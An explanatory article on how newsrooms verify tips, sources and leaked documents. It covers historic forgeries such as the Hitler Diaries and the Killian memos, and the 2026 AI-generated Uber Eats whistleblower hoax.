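# How newsrooms verify sources when tips, writers and leaked documents can be machine-made

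## What a newsroom checks before it trusts a tip

News organisations learn much of what they publish from people outside their staff. A tip is information that someone sends to a journalist in the hope that the journalist will investigate it, and it may be anything from one sentence in a messaging app to a database with hundreds of thousands of records. A pitch is a proposal for a story, an article or an interview, and it may come from a freelance writer, a publicist or, more recently, software. Before an editor prints anything based on a tip or pitch, someone in the newsroom has to find out whether to believe it, which journalists call verification.

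Newsrooms rely on publicists' pitches far more than on tips. In the survey for Cision's *2026 State of the Media Report* (2026), 66% of journalists named publicists' material among the resources they most often use to find stories, and 17% named tip lines or anonymous submissions. Cision sells software to publicists and recruited its 1,899 respondents through its own databases, so the 66% figure may be too high. Tip lines still matter because whistleblowers use them, and a false accusation sent to one can ruin somebody.

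Few of the rules for handling such material are written down. Jack Fuller, a former editor of the *Chicago Tribune*, wrote in *News Values* that journalists mostly learn by example when they may print a statement as fact, and that standards differ between newsrooms and sometimes contradict each other. The news agency AP publishes its rules, which are among the stricter ones.

### Four questions about one memo

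In a hypothetical case, a stranger sends a regional newspaper a memo in which the operations manager of the local water utility complains that the utility's laboratory skipped a year of lead tests at a primary school. The newspaper has to answer four questions that people often confuse: who sent the memo, whether it is genuine, whether the laboratory skipped the tests, and why the memo arrived this week.

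Confirming who wrote a memo doesn't establish whether its claims are true. If the manager did write the memo saying the utility skipped water tests, he may still be wrong or lying. He may have feuded with the head of the laboratory for years, and the sample log may show a test every month. A forged memo can also make a true claim. Suppose a technician watched her colleagues skip the tests while children drank the untested water, but had no paper to prove it and typed the memo herself on the utility's letterhead. A newspaper that prints her memo will probably lose the true story, because the utility can expose the forgery and never discuss the tests.

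Authentication means establishing that a document is what it purports to be. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a report from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, compares it to Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires enough evidence to support a finding that an item "is what the proponent claims it is". A court can admit a letter on this basis without deciding whether the letter is accurate. The report gives the example of a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school. Even if the photograph is real, the fragment may not have come from an Iranian missile, and reporters had to consult experts to determine whether it did.

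Corroboration means confirming a claim through evidence that does not depend on the person who first made it. Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), the companion to the report, uses "verification" in roughly this narrower sense and warns that neither authentication nor verification can replace the other. For the water memo, authentication means establishing whether the manager wrote it, while corroboration means checking its claims against the sample log.

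A newsroom has to check the sender's identity separately from the document, because an honest official writing under his own name can pass on a forgery that fooled him, and an anonymous crank can forward a real memo. Reporters also consider why the sender is leaking the document now. Nieman Reports' *The Ethics of Leaks* describes scrutinizing a leaker's motives as a long-standing part of investigative journalism, and a course from the training site Media Helping Media teaches reporters to tell a principled whistleblower from a spin doctor with a calculated leak. A bad motive does not make a document false, but it is useful mainly for working out what may be missing. If the memo turns up a week before the utility's board votes on closing the laboratory, the reporter should ask whether the laboratory ever replied to it, and where that reply is.

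### From inbox to correction

Newsrooms sort tips quickly before checking any of them. Tips pages commonly ask for a specific claim, documents or other evidence, and the names of people who can confirm it, and a message with none of these rarely gets far. The New York Times opened a page of encrypted channels for tips in December 2016. Its deputy investigations editor told Poynter (2017) that about 30% of what came in was plainly unusable. The page was receiving more than 100 tips a day by the time the Times published *How to Tell Us a Secret*, a later account of it. Staff quickly discarded about a third, sent another third that were urgent to the desks best able to vet them, and kept the rest for the investigations team. All of this was before anyone could produce a tip with a language model. Good material can also be missed at this stage because staff lack time. Micah Lee, who handled leaked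 data for the news site The Intercept (2023), wrote that he ignored most of the datasets that reached him.

If the water memo passes the sorting, a reporter writes back to ask how the sender got it and whether the sender saw anything first-hand. She will usually want a name too, so that the newsroom knows who the source is even if she promises never to print it. AP allows unnamed sources only if they are reliable and in a position to know, and only when they provide information, rather than opinion, that is vital to the story and can't be obtained any other way.

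Then she authenticates the document, and how she does so depends on what it is. With a memo, she might compare the layout and reference number with those of other memos from the utility, or show it to the person it was addressed to. Lee once had to authenticate hundreds of thousands of patient records that an anonymous hacker had taken from telehealth companies working with an anti-vaccine group. He opened an account on one company's site and saw that it asked for exactly the information in the records. The format was right, but somebody could have invented the patients. So he matched their email addresses against a separate hacked dataset from the social network Gab, and found several patients who had posted there about their treatment.

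Corroboration usually takes longest. For anonymous material, AP routinely requires more than one independent source. Three employees who have all read the manager's memo count as one source, because their information comes from the same document. The school caretaker who would have let the samplers in is a separate source, and so is the regulator who should have received the results. Deep Throat, the anonymous source who helped *The Washington Post* with the Watergate scandal in the 1970s, mostly pointed the reporters to things they then had to confirm by ordinary means, as the Society of Environmental Journalists notes.

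Before publication, reporters give the accused a chance to answer, a practice they call the no-surprises rule. In an investigation, this often ends with a letter that, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network, lists the critical assertions in bullet points, asks for a last interview and sets a deadline. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* column cites BBC guidance that the time allowed for a reply should depend on how complex the allegations are, whether their subject already knows of them, and how urgent publication is. It also quotes Will Fitzgibbon of the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, whose rule of thumb for uncooperative subjects is to make five earnest attempts to get a response.

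Fairness is one reason for the rule. The American radio programme Marketplace reminds staff in its standards that a damning allegation can do serious harm even if it later proves false. Asking the accused for a response also catches errors that no examination of the document would reveal, because the accused often holds the evidence that would refute the charge. In the feud version of the water story, the utility replies with twelve months of test results and the newsroom drops the story. The weakness is that a guilty utility can reply that the memo is fake. Schellmann and colleagues observe that such a dismissal is now very easy to make. The benefit the guilty gain from it is usually called the liar's dividend.

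Editors then review the draft, as do lawyers if the story is risky. Media Helping Media's *Quick Guide* to investigative sub-editing describes the job as testing the strength of the evidence, challenging assumptions, finding gaps, and assessing legal and ethical risk. At AP a manager must approve any use of anonymous material. The protection these checks provide varies a good deal. Schellmann and colleagues point out that reporters on deadline generally check their own facts, and that dedicated fact-checkers are often junior or freelance and easy to overrule.

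The published story should let readers judge some of this for themselves. AP reporters must describe, as far as they can, how they obtained leaked documents, and give the source's motive where it is relevant. In The Intercept, Lee advises newsrooms to explain briefly why they are confident in the data, and to say openly if they could not authenticate it. If the story still turns out to be wrong, the newsroom corrects it, but by then the accused has already had to live with it.

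In practice, reporters follow this order loosely. The reporter may go back to the document after the utility replies, or reconsider the first source after talking to a second.

### What each kind of sender asks an editor to believe

A newsroom can follow up an ordinary tip without trusting it much, because it does the reporting itself. At first, the sender is mainly asking for the newsroom's time.

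A freelance pitch differs from a tip because the writer is offering to do the reporting. An editor who accepts one trusts that the writer exists and spoke to the people quoted. The editor also relies on the writer for some of the checking, even though the writer needs to be checked too. Nuñez (2026), in *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals*, interviewed a Toronto magazine editor who followed up a suspicious pitch and uncovered a freelancer with fake stories in major outlets.

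A publicist's motive is clear, because a client is paying. But the journalist takes it on trust that the psychologist or property expert being offered is real and has the qualifications listed in the email. Until recently, that was a fairly safe assumption. Waugh (2026), in *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content*, reported on another three widely quoted experts who appear not to exist. In Cision's survey, most journalists received more than 50 pitches a week and found only a fraction of them worth considering, so checking every expert is a lot to ask.

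A document dump is a large set of files that someone releases or hands over at once, usually without the owner's consent. The newsroom has to trust the whole set as well as each file, because someone may have removed awkward pages or slipped a forgery in among the real ones. No reporter can read it all, so newsrooms now search such collections with AI. *The New York Times* built a search tool for the Epstein files, the mass release in early 2026 of records about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to *Epstein Files Engine* (2026), more than 100 journalists had asked it 4,500 questions by mid-June, and at least 20 of the resulting reports contributed to published articles. The developers told reporters to distrust its statistical claims, check each finding against the cited documents, and always add their own reporting. Such a tool helps reporters find documents faster, but they still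 have to corroborate what the documents say.

### Effort as evidence of sincerity

Journalists have long made a further check, half-consciously, that is not in the written rules. They ask who would go to so much trouble for a lie. A supposed whistleblower sent Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, a fake Uber Eats badge and an 18-page technical paper. In *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, Newton wrote that for most of his career such a paper would have seemed highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to put together. AI can now generate the paper in minutes and the badge in seconds.

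Economists explain this kind of inference with signalling theory. As *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) applies the theory to writing, a signal is useful only to the extent that it is credible, and the effort or risk of producing it is part of what makes it credible. A real leaker has to copy the internal report and take whatever risk that carries. A forger once had to write it, which took expertise and weeks of work. That difference is why a detailed document was worth something as evidence.

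A detailed internal document is weaker evidence that a source is sincere when forgeries are easy to make. Suppose 100 strangers send a newspaper serious accusations, and half of them are hoaxers. Of the 50 sincere senders, 20 can attach a detailed internal document. If a forgery takes weeks, perhaps one hoaxer makes one, so 20 of the 21 documents are real, and a sincere sender is 20 times as likely as a hoaxer to attach one. If a forgery takes minutes, 20 hoaxers may do it. Half the documents are then fake, and the editor learns nothing about a sender's sincerity from receiving one. If all 50 hoaxers attach a document, only 20 of 70 are real, and a detailed document becomes a mild reason for suspicion.

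Nobody seems to have measured this in newsrooms, but economists have measured something close to it on a freelance job site. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before language models, workers who spent longer on an application matched it more closely to the job post. Among applications written with the site's AI tool, more time went with a poorer match, though the average match was better than before at every level of effort. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that after such a tool arrived, the correlation between a tailored cover letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The drop was immediate, and larger among experienced employers, who presumably noticed the change sooner.

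The parallel between application letters and technical papers is loose. More than three quarters of the earlier applications in Galdin and Silbert's data took under two minutes, and a letter written that quickly was never strong evidence of anything. Forging a technical paper used to take far more work, so the paper was stronger evidence and had more of its value to lose. Cui and colleagues report that employers then turned to workers' histories, which may be the more useful finding for editors. A newsroom that does the same will favour sources and writers it already knows. That is sensible, but it puts the laboratory technician, who has never written to a journalist before, at a disadvantage.

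AI agents remove the little effort that sending a tip still took. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, such as finding a reporter's address, sending a tip and answering the follow-up questions. When an agent sends the tip, the reporter has to ask which person set it to work and whether that person knows what it sent. *Fake Caroline* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes the influx of AI-written pitches that editors already face.

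Evidence outside the sender's control stays more reliable. When another source gave Lee a saved copy of a private Twitter group's messages, he logged in to her account with her consent and found what looked like the same messages on Twitter's own site, where only an insider at the company could have planted fakes. But Schellmann and colleagues warn that forgers can now fabricate the websites, public records and telephone voices that reporters used to check claims against, so establishing one fact increasingly means establishing the facts beneath it. The reporter with the water memo should get the utility's number from somewhere the sender could not have altered, not from the memo's letterhead, and then call to ask for the sample log.

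## How forged documents got past newsrooms before AI

Newsrooms fell for forged documents long before AI could write them. The West German magazine *Stern* did so in 1983, the American network CBS very probably did in 2004, and the *Los Angeles Times* did in 2008. All three had somebody examine the papers first, but the examinations covered too little, and outsiders found what the newsrooms had missed within two weeks of publication. In 2023 a small British outlet, Novara Media, received a carefully made fake but never published it as real.

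### *Stern* and the Hitler Diaries

On 22 April 1983 *Stern* announced that its reporter Gerd Heidemann had found Adolf Hitler's diaries. The magazine had paid 9.3 million marks, then more than $4 million, for 62 volumes (60 or 61 in other accounts), according to German History in Documents and Images' *Stern Presents Hitler's Diaries (April 1983)*. A forger named Konrad Kujau had written the diaries, which had supposedly survived a real plane crash in 1945.

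*Stern* had begun checking a year earlier, without telling the checkers what it had. In April 1982 two of its journalists visited the West German Federal Archives and showed the archivist responsible for Nazi party records a few loose sheets in what looked like Hitler's handwriting. Josef Henke's *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries* recounts that they never mentioned diaries. The archivist told them that historians could do little with scattered pages of unknown origin, and that the journalists needed handwriting experts and laboratory tests.

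The handwriting results came back first, and they were wrong. A state police office compared four of the documents with Hitler autographs and concluded in May 1982 that they seemed to be in his hand. By Henke's account, the police had used genuine autographs from the archives. He thought the imitation of Hitler's handwriting was close to a masterpiece. *Stern* later told him that an American and a Swiss expert agreed with the police. People often say the experts unknowingly compared Kujau's forgeries with his other forgeries, which may be true of the samples given to the American and the Swiss.

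Even correct authentication would have covered very little of what *Stern* was buying. Gerhard Weinberg, a historian whom the magazine brought to its press conference, pointed out there that the handwriting studies dealt with documents found alongside the diaries, not the diaries themselves, according to a report of 27 April 1983 in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. The Christian Science Monitor's *New twist swells uproar over alleged Hitler diaries* (1983) reported that, according to the head of the Federal Archives, his office had pronounced eight documents genuine, and only one of them seemed to come from the diaries.

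Laboratory testing was slower but came closer to the truth. The federal criminal police received nine documents in July 1982. On 28 March 1983 their expert told Henke, with Heidemann present, that at least one sheet might contain paper whiteners unknown in Hitler's lifetime. The expert wanted a paper chemist's opinion before committing himself. *Stern* announced its discovery 25 days later without waiting for the result.

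By then it had sold serial rights to other newspapers, including Britain's *Sunday Times*. The British historian Hugh Trevor-Roper had vouched for the diaries and then began to doubt them. The Independent's *The Hitler Diaries* repeats an allegation that Rupert Murdoch, who owned the *Sunday Times*, overrode him at the last minute and ordered publication. At the press conference, Trevor-Roper said he had mistakenly believed there was definite proof linking the volumes to the crashed plane. He regretted that the normal methods of historical examination had "to a certain extent been sacrificed to a journalistic scoop". Heidemann still would not say who had supplied the diaries.

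Once Henke could choose three volumes himself, he and a colleague, Klaus Oldenhage, soon exposed the diaries as forgeries. They read the volumes separately so that neither would influence the other. A newspaper reader of the 1930s would have known almost everything in them, and one entry mentioned a law that was never issued. After reading four more volumes, they found that Kujau had copied much of his material, errors included, from the Nazi party newspaper and a postwar edition of Hitler's speeches by Max Domarus. In August 1937 Hitler had sent Ritter von Epp a telegram congratulating him on fifty years since he joined the army. Kujau reversed the names and had von Epp congratulate Hitler, which was impossible because Hitler was only 48.

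Some interior ministry officials had doubted that mistakes of this kind were enough. The physical evidence was harder to dispute, since government laboratories found that the paper, ink and binding did not date from the 1930s or early 1940s. Time's *Hitler's Forged Diaries* described polyester thread in the binding, which manufacturers did not produce until after the war, and typed labels that were dated nine years apart but showed no additional typewriter wear. The Forward noted that Kujau had put an ornate F on the covers instead of an A. On 6 May the archives announced that the diaries were forgeries.

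Henke insisted that the job had not been difficult and that any historian of the period could have done it. *Stern* employed such historians, but the reporters and businessmen running the project excluded them. Time reported that two outsiders, the biographer Joachim Fest and the historian Eberhard Jäckel, thought the diaries probably belonged to a cache of fake Hitler material that someone had offered them four years earlier. A few discreet phone calls might have saved *Stern* its 9.3 million marks, but the magazine wanted to protect its scoop.

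### CBS and the Killian memos

On 8 September 2004, two months before a presidential election, the CBS programme *60 Minutes Wednesday* broadcast a report on George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard in the early 1970s. It used memos supposedly taken from the personal files of Jerry Killian, Bush's squadron commander, who had died in 1984. The memos appeared to show Killian complaining that Bush had not taken a medical examination as ordered, and that a superior wanted a flattering evaluation of Bush.

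The producer, Mary Mapes, got photocopies from Bill Burkett, a retired Texas Army National Guard officer who said a fellow Guardsman had given them to him. The first two reached her on 2 September and the others three days later, so CBS had less than a week to check them. It hired four document examiners, two of whom raised concerns before the broadcast. The programme relied on an examiner who had vouched for only one signature on one memo, but it told viewers that an expert had authenticated the documents.

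CBS also treated two conversations as confirmation. Someone from the programme read the memos over the telephone to Killian's former superior, who had not seen them and later said he thought they were fake. On the morning of the broadcast, CBS showed the memos to the White House communications director, who did not dispute them. But Killian was dead, and the director had no way of knowing what he had kept in his private files, so the lack of an objection was not evidence that Killian wrote them.

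Critics online began challenging the memos' authenticity within hours, because CBS had put copies on its website. The letters were proportionally spaced, and in places a small raised "th" followed a number, both unusual on office typewriters of the time. Typing the text into Microsoft Word with its default settings produced a nearly identical document. CBS defended its report for almost two weeks, then apologised after Burkett admitted that he had lied about where he got the papers.

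CBS commissioned an independent review from Dick Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, and Louis Boccardi, a former head of AP. Their 224-page report of January 2005 concluded that CBS staff had repeatedly failed to meet basic journalistic standards and had made matters worse by defending the story with misleading statements, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Independent review of CBS Bush report scathing*. No examiner had clearly authenticated any of the memos. Nobody at CBS had found and interviewed the Guardsman whom Burkett first named as his source. Nobody had carefully compared the memos with official Guard records either, though doing so would have revealed discrepancies in format and content.

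According to PBS (2005), the panel found that experienced people had let this through partly because of a new management team, competition, and "great deference" to a respected producer and to the anchor, Dan Rather. The president of CBS News had explicitly urged caution before the broadcast, evidently with little effect. CBS fired Mapes and demanded the resignations of three executives.

The case against the memos is strong but circumstantial. No one has confessed to forging them, and the panel itself declined to rule on whether they were genuine. In *The Flawed Report on Dan Rather*, the lawyer James Goodale (2005) objected to the panel's treatment of CBS and called the memos only "allegedly forged". Killian's former secretary told CBS that she had not typed them, but that they reflected what he had thought at the time. If she was right, CBS was in the same position as a newspaper that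 printed the laboratory technician's homemade memo about the missing water tests. It may have had a true story, but it spent the rest of the campaign season arguing about whether a typewriter had produced the memos.

### The *Los Angeles Times* and the FBI reports

On 17 March 2008 the *Los Angeles Times* published a story on its website about a 1994 attack on the rapper Tupac Shakur at a New York recording studio. Chuck Philips, a Pulitzer Prize winner, reported that associates of the music executive Sean Combs had arranged the attack. He cited FBI reports of interviews with informants, which agents record on a form called a 302. The story and related features drew nearly a million hits, more than anything else on the site that year, according to CBS News' *LA Times Apologizes To Diddy, Readers*.

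Philips had found the 302s in a federal court file in Florida. Years later, he gave his side in *Tupac Shakur, the Los Angeles Times, and Why I'm Still Unemployed*, describing an unsolicited call in late 2007 from James Sabatino, who was in prison for fraud and told him where to look. Philips did not know Sabatino but came to trust him after Sabatino pointed him to several authentic court records. Placing forged documents alongside real ones can make the forgeries more believable, and this tactic reappeared on a much larger scale in the 2017 leak of emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign.

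The newspaper did check the 302s. A former FBI agent looked at them for Philips and thought they were legitimate, and editors and lawyers read them. Philips says he also faxed them, weeks before publication, to the lawyer for one of the men they implicated, and that the lawyer did not question their authenticity. Philips considered the documents "beyond reproach" because they came from a court.

The reports' presence in the court file was no evidence of who wrote them, because Sabatino had filed the lawsuit against Combs himself and submitted the reports as exhibits. AP has strict rules on anonymous material, but it had relied on the same documents in a story about the lawsuit the previous November. It published a corrective story on 28 March, according to its own report carried by 6abc.

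William Bastone, who edited The Smoking Gun, a website specialising in legal documents, had seen many 302s. He downloaded the ones the *Times* had posted and thought the type, font and spacing were "way off", he said in CBS News' *How The Smoking Gun Exposed a Fraud*. Reports supposedly written in 2002 looked typewritten. His staff of three compared them with court papers Sabatino had prepared without a lawyer. They then examined the contents, much of which was demonstrably false and made Sabatino out to be a big name in rap.

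Bastone telephoned Philips on 25 March and published his findings the next day. An FBI spokesman told AP that the agency could not find the documents in its records. Hiller and Stanton, the newspaper's publisher and editor, told their staff, "Simply stated, we got duped" (*Note to staff on the Tupac Shakur investigative piece*, 2008). The newspaper retracted the story on 7 April. The retraction, reproduced in LA Observed's *L.A. Times fully 'retracts' Tupac Shakur story* (2008), withdrew every suggestion that the three men it named had played any part in the attack.

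The *Times* later disclosed a worse problem than the typeface. In a statement printed in LA Weekly's *Los Angeles Times responds to Chuck Philips demand that the paper take back its retraction*, the newspaper wrote that Sabatino had also supplied significant information that the article attributed to an anonymous source. If so, the anonymous source and the FBI reports seemed to confirm each other, but both came from Sabatino. Examining the 302s more closely would not necessarily have revealed this, but an editor who knew both the name of every source and who had filed each exhibit could have seen it.

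Philips disputes this account. He says he had finished his reporting before he heard of Sabatino, and that his evidence came from two of the attackers and three other men familiar with the crime. He says the editors and a lawyer rebuilt the article around the 302s, because quoting official documents is legally safer, and replaced references to his unnamed sources with "according to the FBI informant". In 2011 one of those sources publicly confessed to the robbery and said someone had paid him to do it. The *Times* stood by its retraction.

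### Novara Media and the top secret folder

Two art students came to Novara Media's office in May 2023 with a brown folder stamped top secret, which they said they had found on some steps near King's Cross station in London. The folder held a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, apparently from his national security adviser, Tim Barrow. It warned that Britain was "strikingly unprepared" for extreme weather. The folder also held a briefing that seemed to come from the National Security Council.

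In *The Weird Story of the Climate Hoaxers Who Planted Fake 'Top Secret' Papers* (2023), Ash Sarkar, the journalist who met the hoaxers, recalls noticing that the briefing was a word-for-word copy of a public document from the Climate Change Committee, the government's official adviser. That document had already made the front page of *The Guardian*. The classification also made no sense, because nothing in the briefing would put lives at risk. She and her colleagues reasoned that everything that left Barrow's desk might get the stamp. She knew she would regret missing a real story because it had reached her in an odd way.

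So part of her wanted it to be true. She took legal advice, since mishandling official secrets could mean two years in prison, and then emailed the Cabinet Office to ask whether it knew it had lost some top secret papers. She gave it 24 hours to respond. It replied within six minutes that officials already knew someone was distributing falsified documents, and that these were not government papers.

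Sarkar realised that a guilty government might have sent the same reply. She was persuaded because the reply was fast and definite, and because officials did not want the folder back and had sent no police to collect it. This evidence was not conclusive, but she kept going until she found the man who had made the folder, an advertising creative called Jamie, who confessed as soon as she rang him. She reached him partly by luck, because one of the people she had phoned was staying with his sister.

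Jamie and his friends had left about 400 copies around London. He wanted to draw attention to warnings that the press had mostly ignored when they were public. A serving civil servant had suggested using Barrow's name, a retired one had advised on how government papers look, and an expert on secret documents had shown him declassified examples. He had bought thick paper, and a fountain pen for the signature. Sarkar heard that another publication had come closer than hers to running the story as true. Checking had also cost Novara money, mostly in legal fees, and a small outlet can't afford that for every strange folder it receives.

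### What the failures had in common

In each case, people who could have spotted the forgeries were available before publication. *Stern* had historians on its staff, CBS had two examiners who were worried, and the *Times* could have called someone who read 302s professionally. Secrecy is part of the explanation, most clearly at *Stern*, where showing the diaries to more people meant risking the scoop. Strangers caught the problems at CBS and the *Times* quickly because both posted their documents online, and those strangers could have helped just as much a week earlier.

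The experts the newsrooms did consult mostly answered the questions they were asked. The police compared some handwriting, and CBS's examiner looked at a signature. Those were reasonable requests, but the limited answers had turned into general assurances by the time they reached the people deciding whether to publish. An editor who had read the examiner's own words would have known that he had not authenticated the memos.

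None of the three newsrooms traced its documents to an origin it could confirm. Heidemann would not name his supplier. Burkett named one, but CBS did not find and question him. The court file traced the 302s only as far back as Sabatino, though it looked like a complete history.

Competition and belief in the story made newsrooms more willing to accept these gaps. Philips called the FBI papers "just icing on the cake", because they supported what he thought he already knew. That reaction is natural and sometimes reasonable, since a document that fits the other evidence is more likely to be genuine. But a forger who has read the earlier coverage will design a document to fit it, so the fit is informative only if the forger could not have known what the reporter hoped to find.

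These cases are a poor guide to how often newsrooms fall for forgeries, because they are famous for having got through and later been exposed. A reporter who spots a fake in the first hour usually writes nothing about it, and Sarkar's hoax became a story only because she was curious about who had made it. Forgeries that nobody caught are missing from the record.

### How much depended on the forger

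The forgers' skill at least partly explains why some checks failed. Kujau's handwriting fooled police examiners who had real samples to compare it with, and the fake 302s satisfied a former FBI agent. In most other respects the forgeries were poor. Kujau bound his volumes with postwar thread and copied another man's mistakes. Sabatino apparently used a typewriter for documents dated 2002, and whoever made the Killian memos apparently used a word processor for documents dated about thirty years earlier.

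AI can help forgers with this part of the work. A language model can check an invented diary against a chronology and catch a telegram whose sender and recipient are reversed. Many genuine 302s are public, and given a few, a model can help a forger match their layout and phrasing. It could also have given Jamie much of the advice he got from two civil servants and an expert on secret papers. It would not have helped Kujau with the thread and glue, but most leaked documents now arrive as files, which have no physical materials to test.

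The other failures came from decisions inside the newsroom and did not depend on the quality of the forgery. *Stern* published while a laboratory result was still pending. CBS treated a whole set of documents as authenticated on the basis of one signature. The *Times*, by its own account, also used the man who supplied the papers as an anonymous source. Editors could have avoided all of these mistakes even in 1983, and they are still possible today.

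AI makes newsrooms' errors with forged documents more damaging. The earlier errors lasted only days or weeks because the forgers had been careless too. Bastone started looking into the 302s because they looked wrong. If Sabatino had used a computer and the right font, the false claims and the gap in the FBI's records would have remained, but someone would have needed another reason to check, and the men named in the story might have waited years for a retraction.

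Sarkar's email would have worked equally well against a perfect forgery, because the Cabinet Office did not need to examine the paper to know that it had not sent the letter. But asking works only if someone is available to ask, knows the answer and is willing to tell the truth. Hitler and Killian were both long dead, and the White House did not know the answer. In 2008 the FBI was available and knew the answer, and it was apparently willing to tell the truth once AP asked.

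## Checking who an anonymous source is

Some anonymous sources won't give their names even to the reporter. The reporter then has to work out whether a stranger could know what the stranger claims to know.

A name alone doesn't verify a source. If the technician at the water utility gives hers, the reporter still has to establish that a person of that name works there, that she is the one writing, and that her job lets her see the sample log. Her access to the log matters most for the story. A newspaper can make some use of a technician whose surname it never learns, provided it is sure she works in the laboratory, but it can do very little with a source in billing, even if it has the person's full name.

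Reporters often start with evidence of employment, such as a payslip or a staff badge. They also ask questions that only an insider should be able to answer, which work best when the reporter already knows the answer. Suppose a source claims to be a technician at a water utility, and a parent has given the newspaper a letter showing a school's last lead result and its sample number. The reporter can give the source the sample number and ask what result the utility's log shows. Someone who has only read about the utility can't answer, however well he writes. A hacker or a former employee might, so a correct answer suggests access to the log but doesn't prove that the source is honest.

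A colleague can vouch for the technician, preferably one the reporter finds herself rather than one the technician suggests. On a call or at a meeting, the reporter can ask questions the technician couldn't prepare for. She can also call the employer's switchboard, using the number on an old water bill, and ask for the technician by name without saying why. If the call is put through, the technician works there. But these checks can expose the technician, because the log may record who opened that entry and the receptionist may remember the call.

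### The Uber Eats whistleblower

On 2 January 2026 a new Reddit user posted a supposed confession, claiming to be a software engineer about to leave a large food delivery company, which he did not name. He wrote that the company slowed down ordinary deliveries so that priority ones looked faster, gave drivers a "desperation score" and hid well-paid orders from those who would accept anything. The post drew more than 87,000 upvotes on Reddit and over 36 million views on X, according to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026).

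Casey Newton wanted a scoop, and this was the kind of story his newsletter, Platformer, existed to cover. He recounts there that the accusations also resembled things delivery companies had really done. He wrote to the man through Reddit, gave him his contact details for the encrypted messaging app Signal, and got a reply nine minutes later. They chatted for half an hour, and the man said other news organisations had wanted more personal information than he was willing to risk sharing. The man also made spelling mistakes of a kind he had not made in the post, which Newton counts among the warning signs.

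Newton told the man to verify his identity, and the man sent a photo of an Uber Eats badge with the name blacked out. Newton thought it looked plausible enough. But with the name hidden, even a real badge would have proved little, because anyone who had photographed a colleague's badge could have sent it.

The 18-page technical paper arrived on Sunday morning and at first fooled Newton. The hoaxer had attributed it to an Uber behavioural economics team, dated it October 2024 and stamped every page confidential. It was full of charts and formulas, and Newton didn't have the technical knowledge to see that they were nonsense. In hindsight, it matched the Reddit post too closely. It backed every accusation in the post, including ones about evading regulators that had no place in a paper on system design, and it ended with a proposal to listen through drivers' phones for crying and arguments.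 The same man had supplied both the paper and the post, so one could not corroborate the other. The *Los Angeles Times* had made a similar mistake with James Sabatino's FBI reports.

The man then pressured Newton by telling him that other reporters had the paper too and asking when he would publish. Other reporters apparently did have it. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes Alex Schultz of the publication Hard Reset, who also exchanged Signal messages with the hoaxer and wrote that the man was circulating the document to journalists.

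Newton felt pressure from competitors but did not publish. He asked whether a current or former colleague could help him understand the paper, and the man replied, "Not really." This was the first request the man could not meet by generating another file. Now suspicious, Newton uploaded the picture of the badge to Google's Gemini, which can detect SynthID, a watermark that Google hides in the images its AI makes. Gemini's check indicated that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture. Newton told the man he needed a name and a LinkedIn profile before they went any further. The man said goodbye and deleted his Signal account a few hours later.

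The badge and the paper got past Newton, at least for a while, but the man failed the last three checks. The watermark was direct evidence of fabrication, though Newton could find it only because the hoaxer had used Google's image generator. The two refusals are weaker evidence, because a real engineer might also decline to give his name or involve a colleague. Suppose nine in ten hoaxers and six in ten real whistleblowers refuse to name themselves. A refusal then multiplies the odds of a hoax by only 1.5, so an editor who started at even odds would put the chance of a hoax at 60%.

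Better evidence came from people who knew the company or the industry. Uber confirmed that badges with the Uber Eats brand do not exist, according to a report by The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*. A guilty company could lie about its badges, but any former employee could contradict it. Newton also showed the paper to a former engineer at a ridesharing company, who pointed out mistakes and explained that such companies write up narrow experiments, not plans for exploiting people. Someone like that is often the best person to ask first, because the question doesn't alert the employer.

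Jones (2026) reported in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some outlets had given the allegations credibility before journalists exposed the evidence as fake. Pixel Envy noticed that The Verge, which had helped expose the fake, still had an earlier post online inviting readers to guess the company.

### A false accuser with a driving licence

In November 2017 a source lied to *The Washington Post* despite doing nearly everything Newton's source would not. She gave a name, spoke on the phone, met two reporters and showed photo identification.

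The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Woman approached Washington Post with false tale about Roy Moore* (2017) carried the *Post*'s own account. The *Post* had just published a woman's allegation that Moore, the Republican Senate candidate in Alabama, had initiated a sexual encounter with her when she was 14. Early the next morning, *Post* reporter Beth Reinhard received an email from someone who hinted that she knew something about Moore and was afraid. When the woman suggested meeting, Reinhard replied that she first had to know more about her. The woman then said her real name was Jaime Phillips. At a restaurant in Virginia, she told Reinhard that Moore had made her pregnant when she was 15 and had driven her to Mississippi for an abortion.

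Phillips kept asking for a guarantee that Moore would lose the election if she came forward. Reinhard said she could not predict that, explained that the newspaper would check the facts, and asked for documents. Phillips complained of "negative energy" and asked for a different reporter.

By then parts of her story had begun to look doubtful. She said she had lived in Alabama only for one summer as a teenager, but her mobile number had an Alabama area code. Reinhard rang the mortgage company where Phillips claimed to work, and the staff said they had no employee of that name. Then Alice Crites, a researcher at the *Post*, found a fundraising page on which a Jaime Phillips announced that she was moving to New York for a job in "the conservative media movement". The name is fairly common, but one of the page's two donors had the same name as Phillips's daughter.

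Stephanie McCrummen, the second reporter, took a printout of the page to the next meeting with Phillips. Colleagues with a camera sat unnoticed at the table beside them. When McCrummen asked for identification, Phillips showed her a Georgia driving licence. When McCrummen asked about the page, Phillips said the job had fallen through, and she soon left. The following Monday, reporters watched Phillips walk into the offices of Project Veritas, an activist group that uses false identities and hidden cameras to embarrass news organisations.

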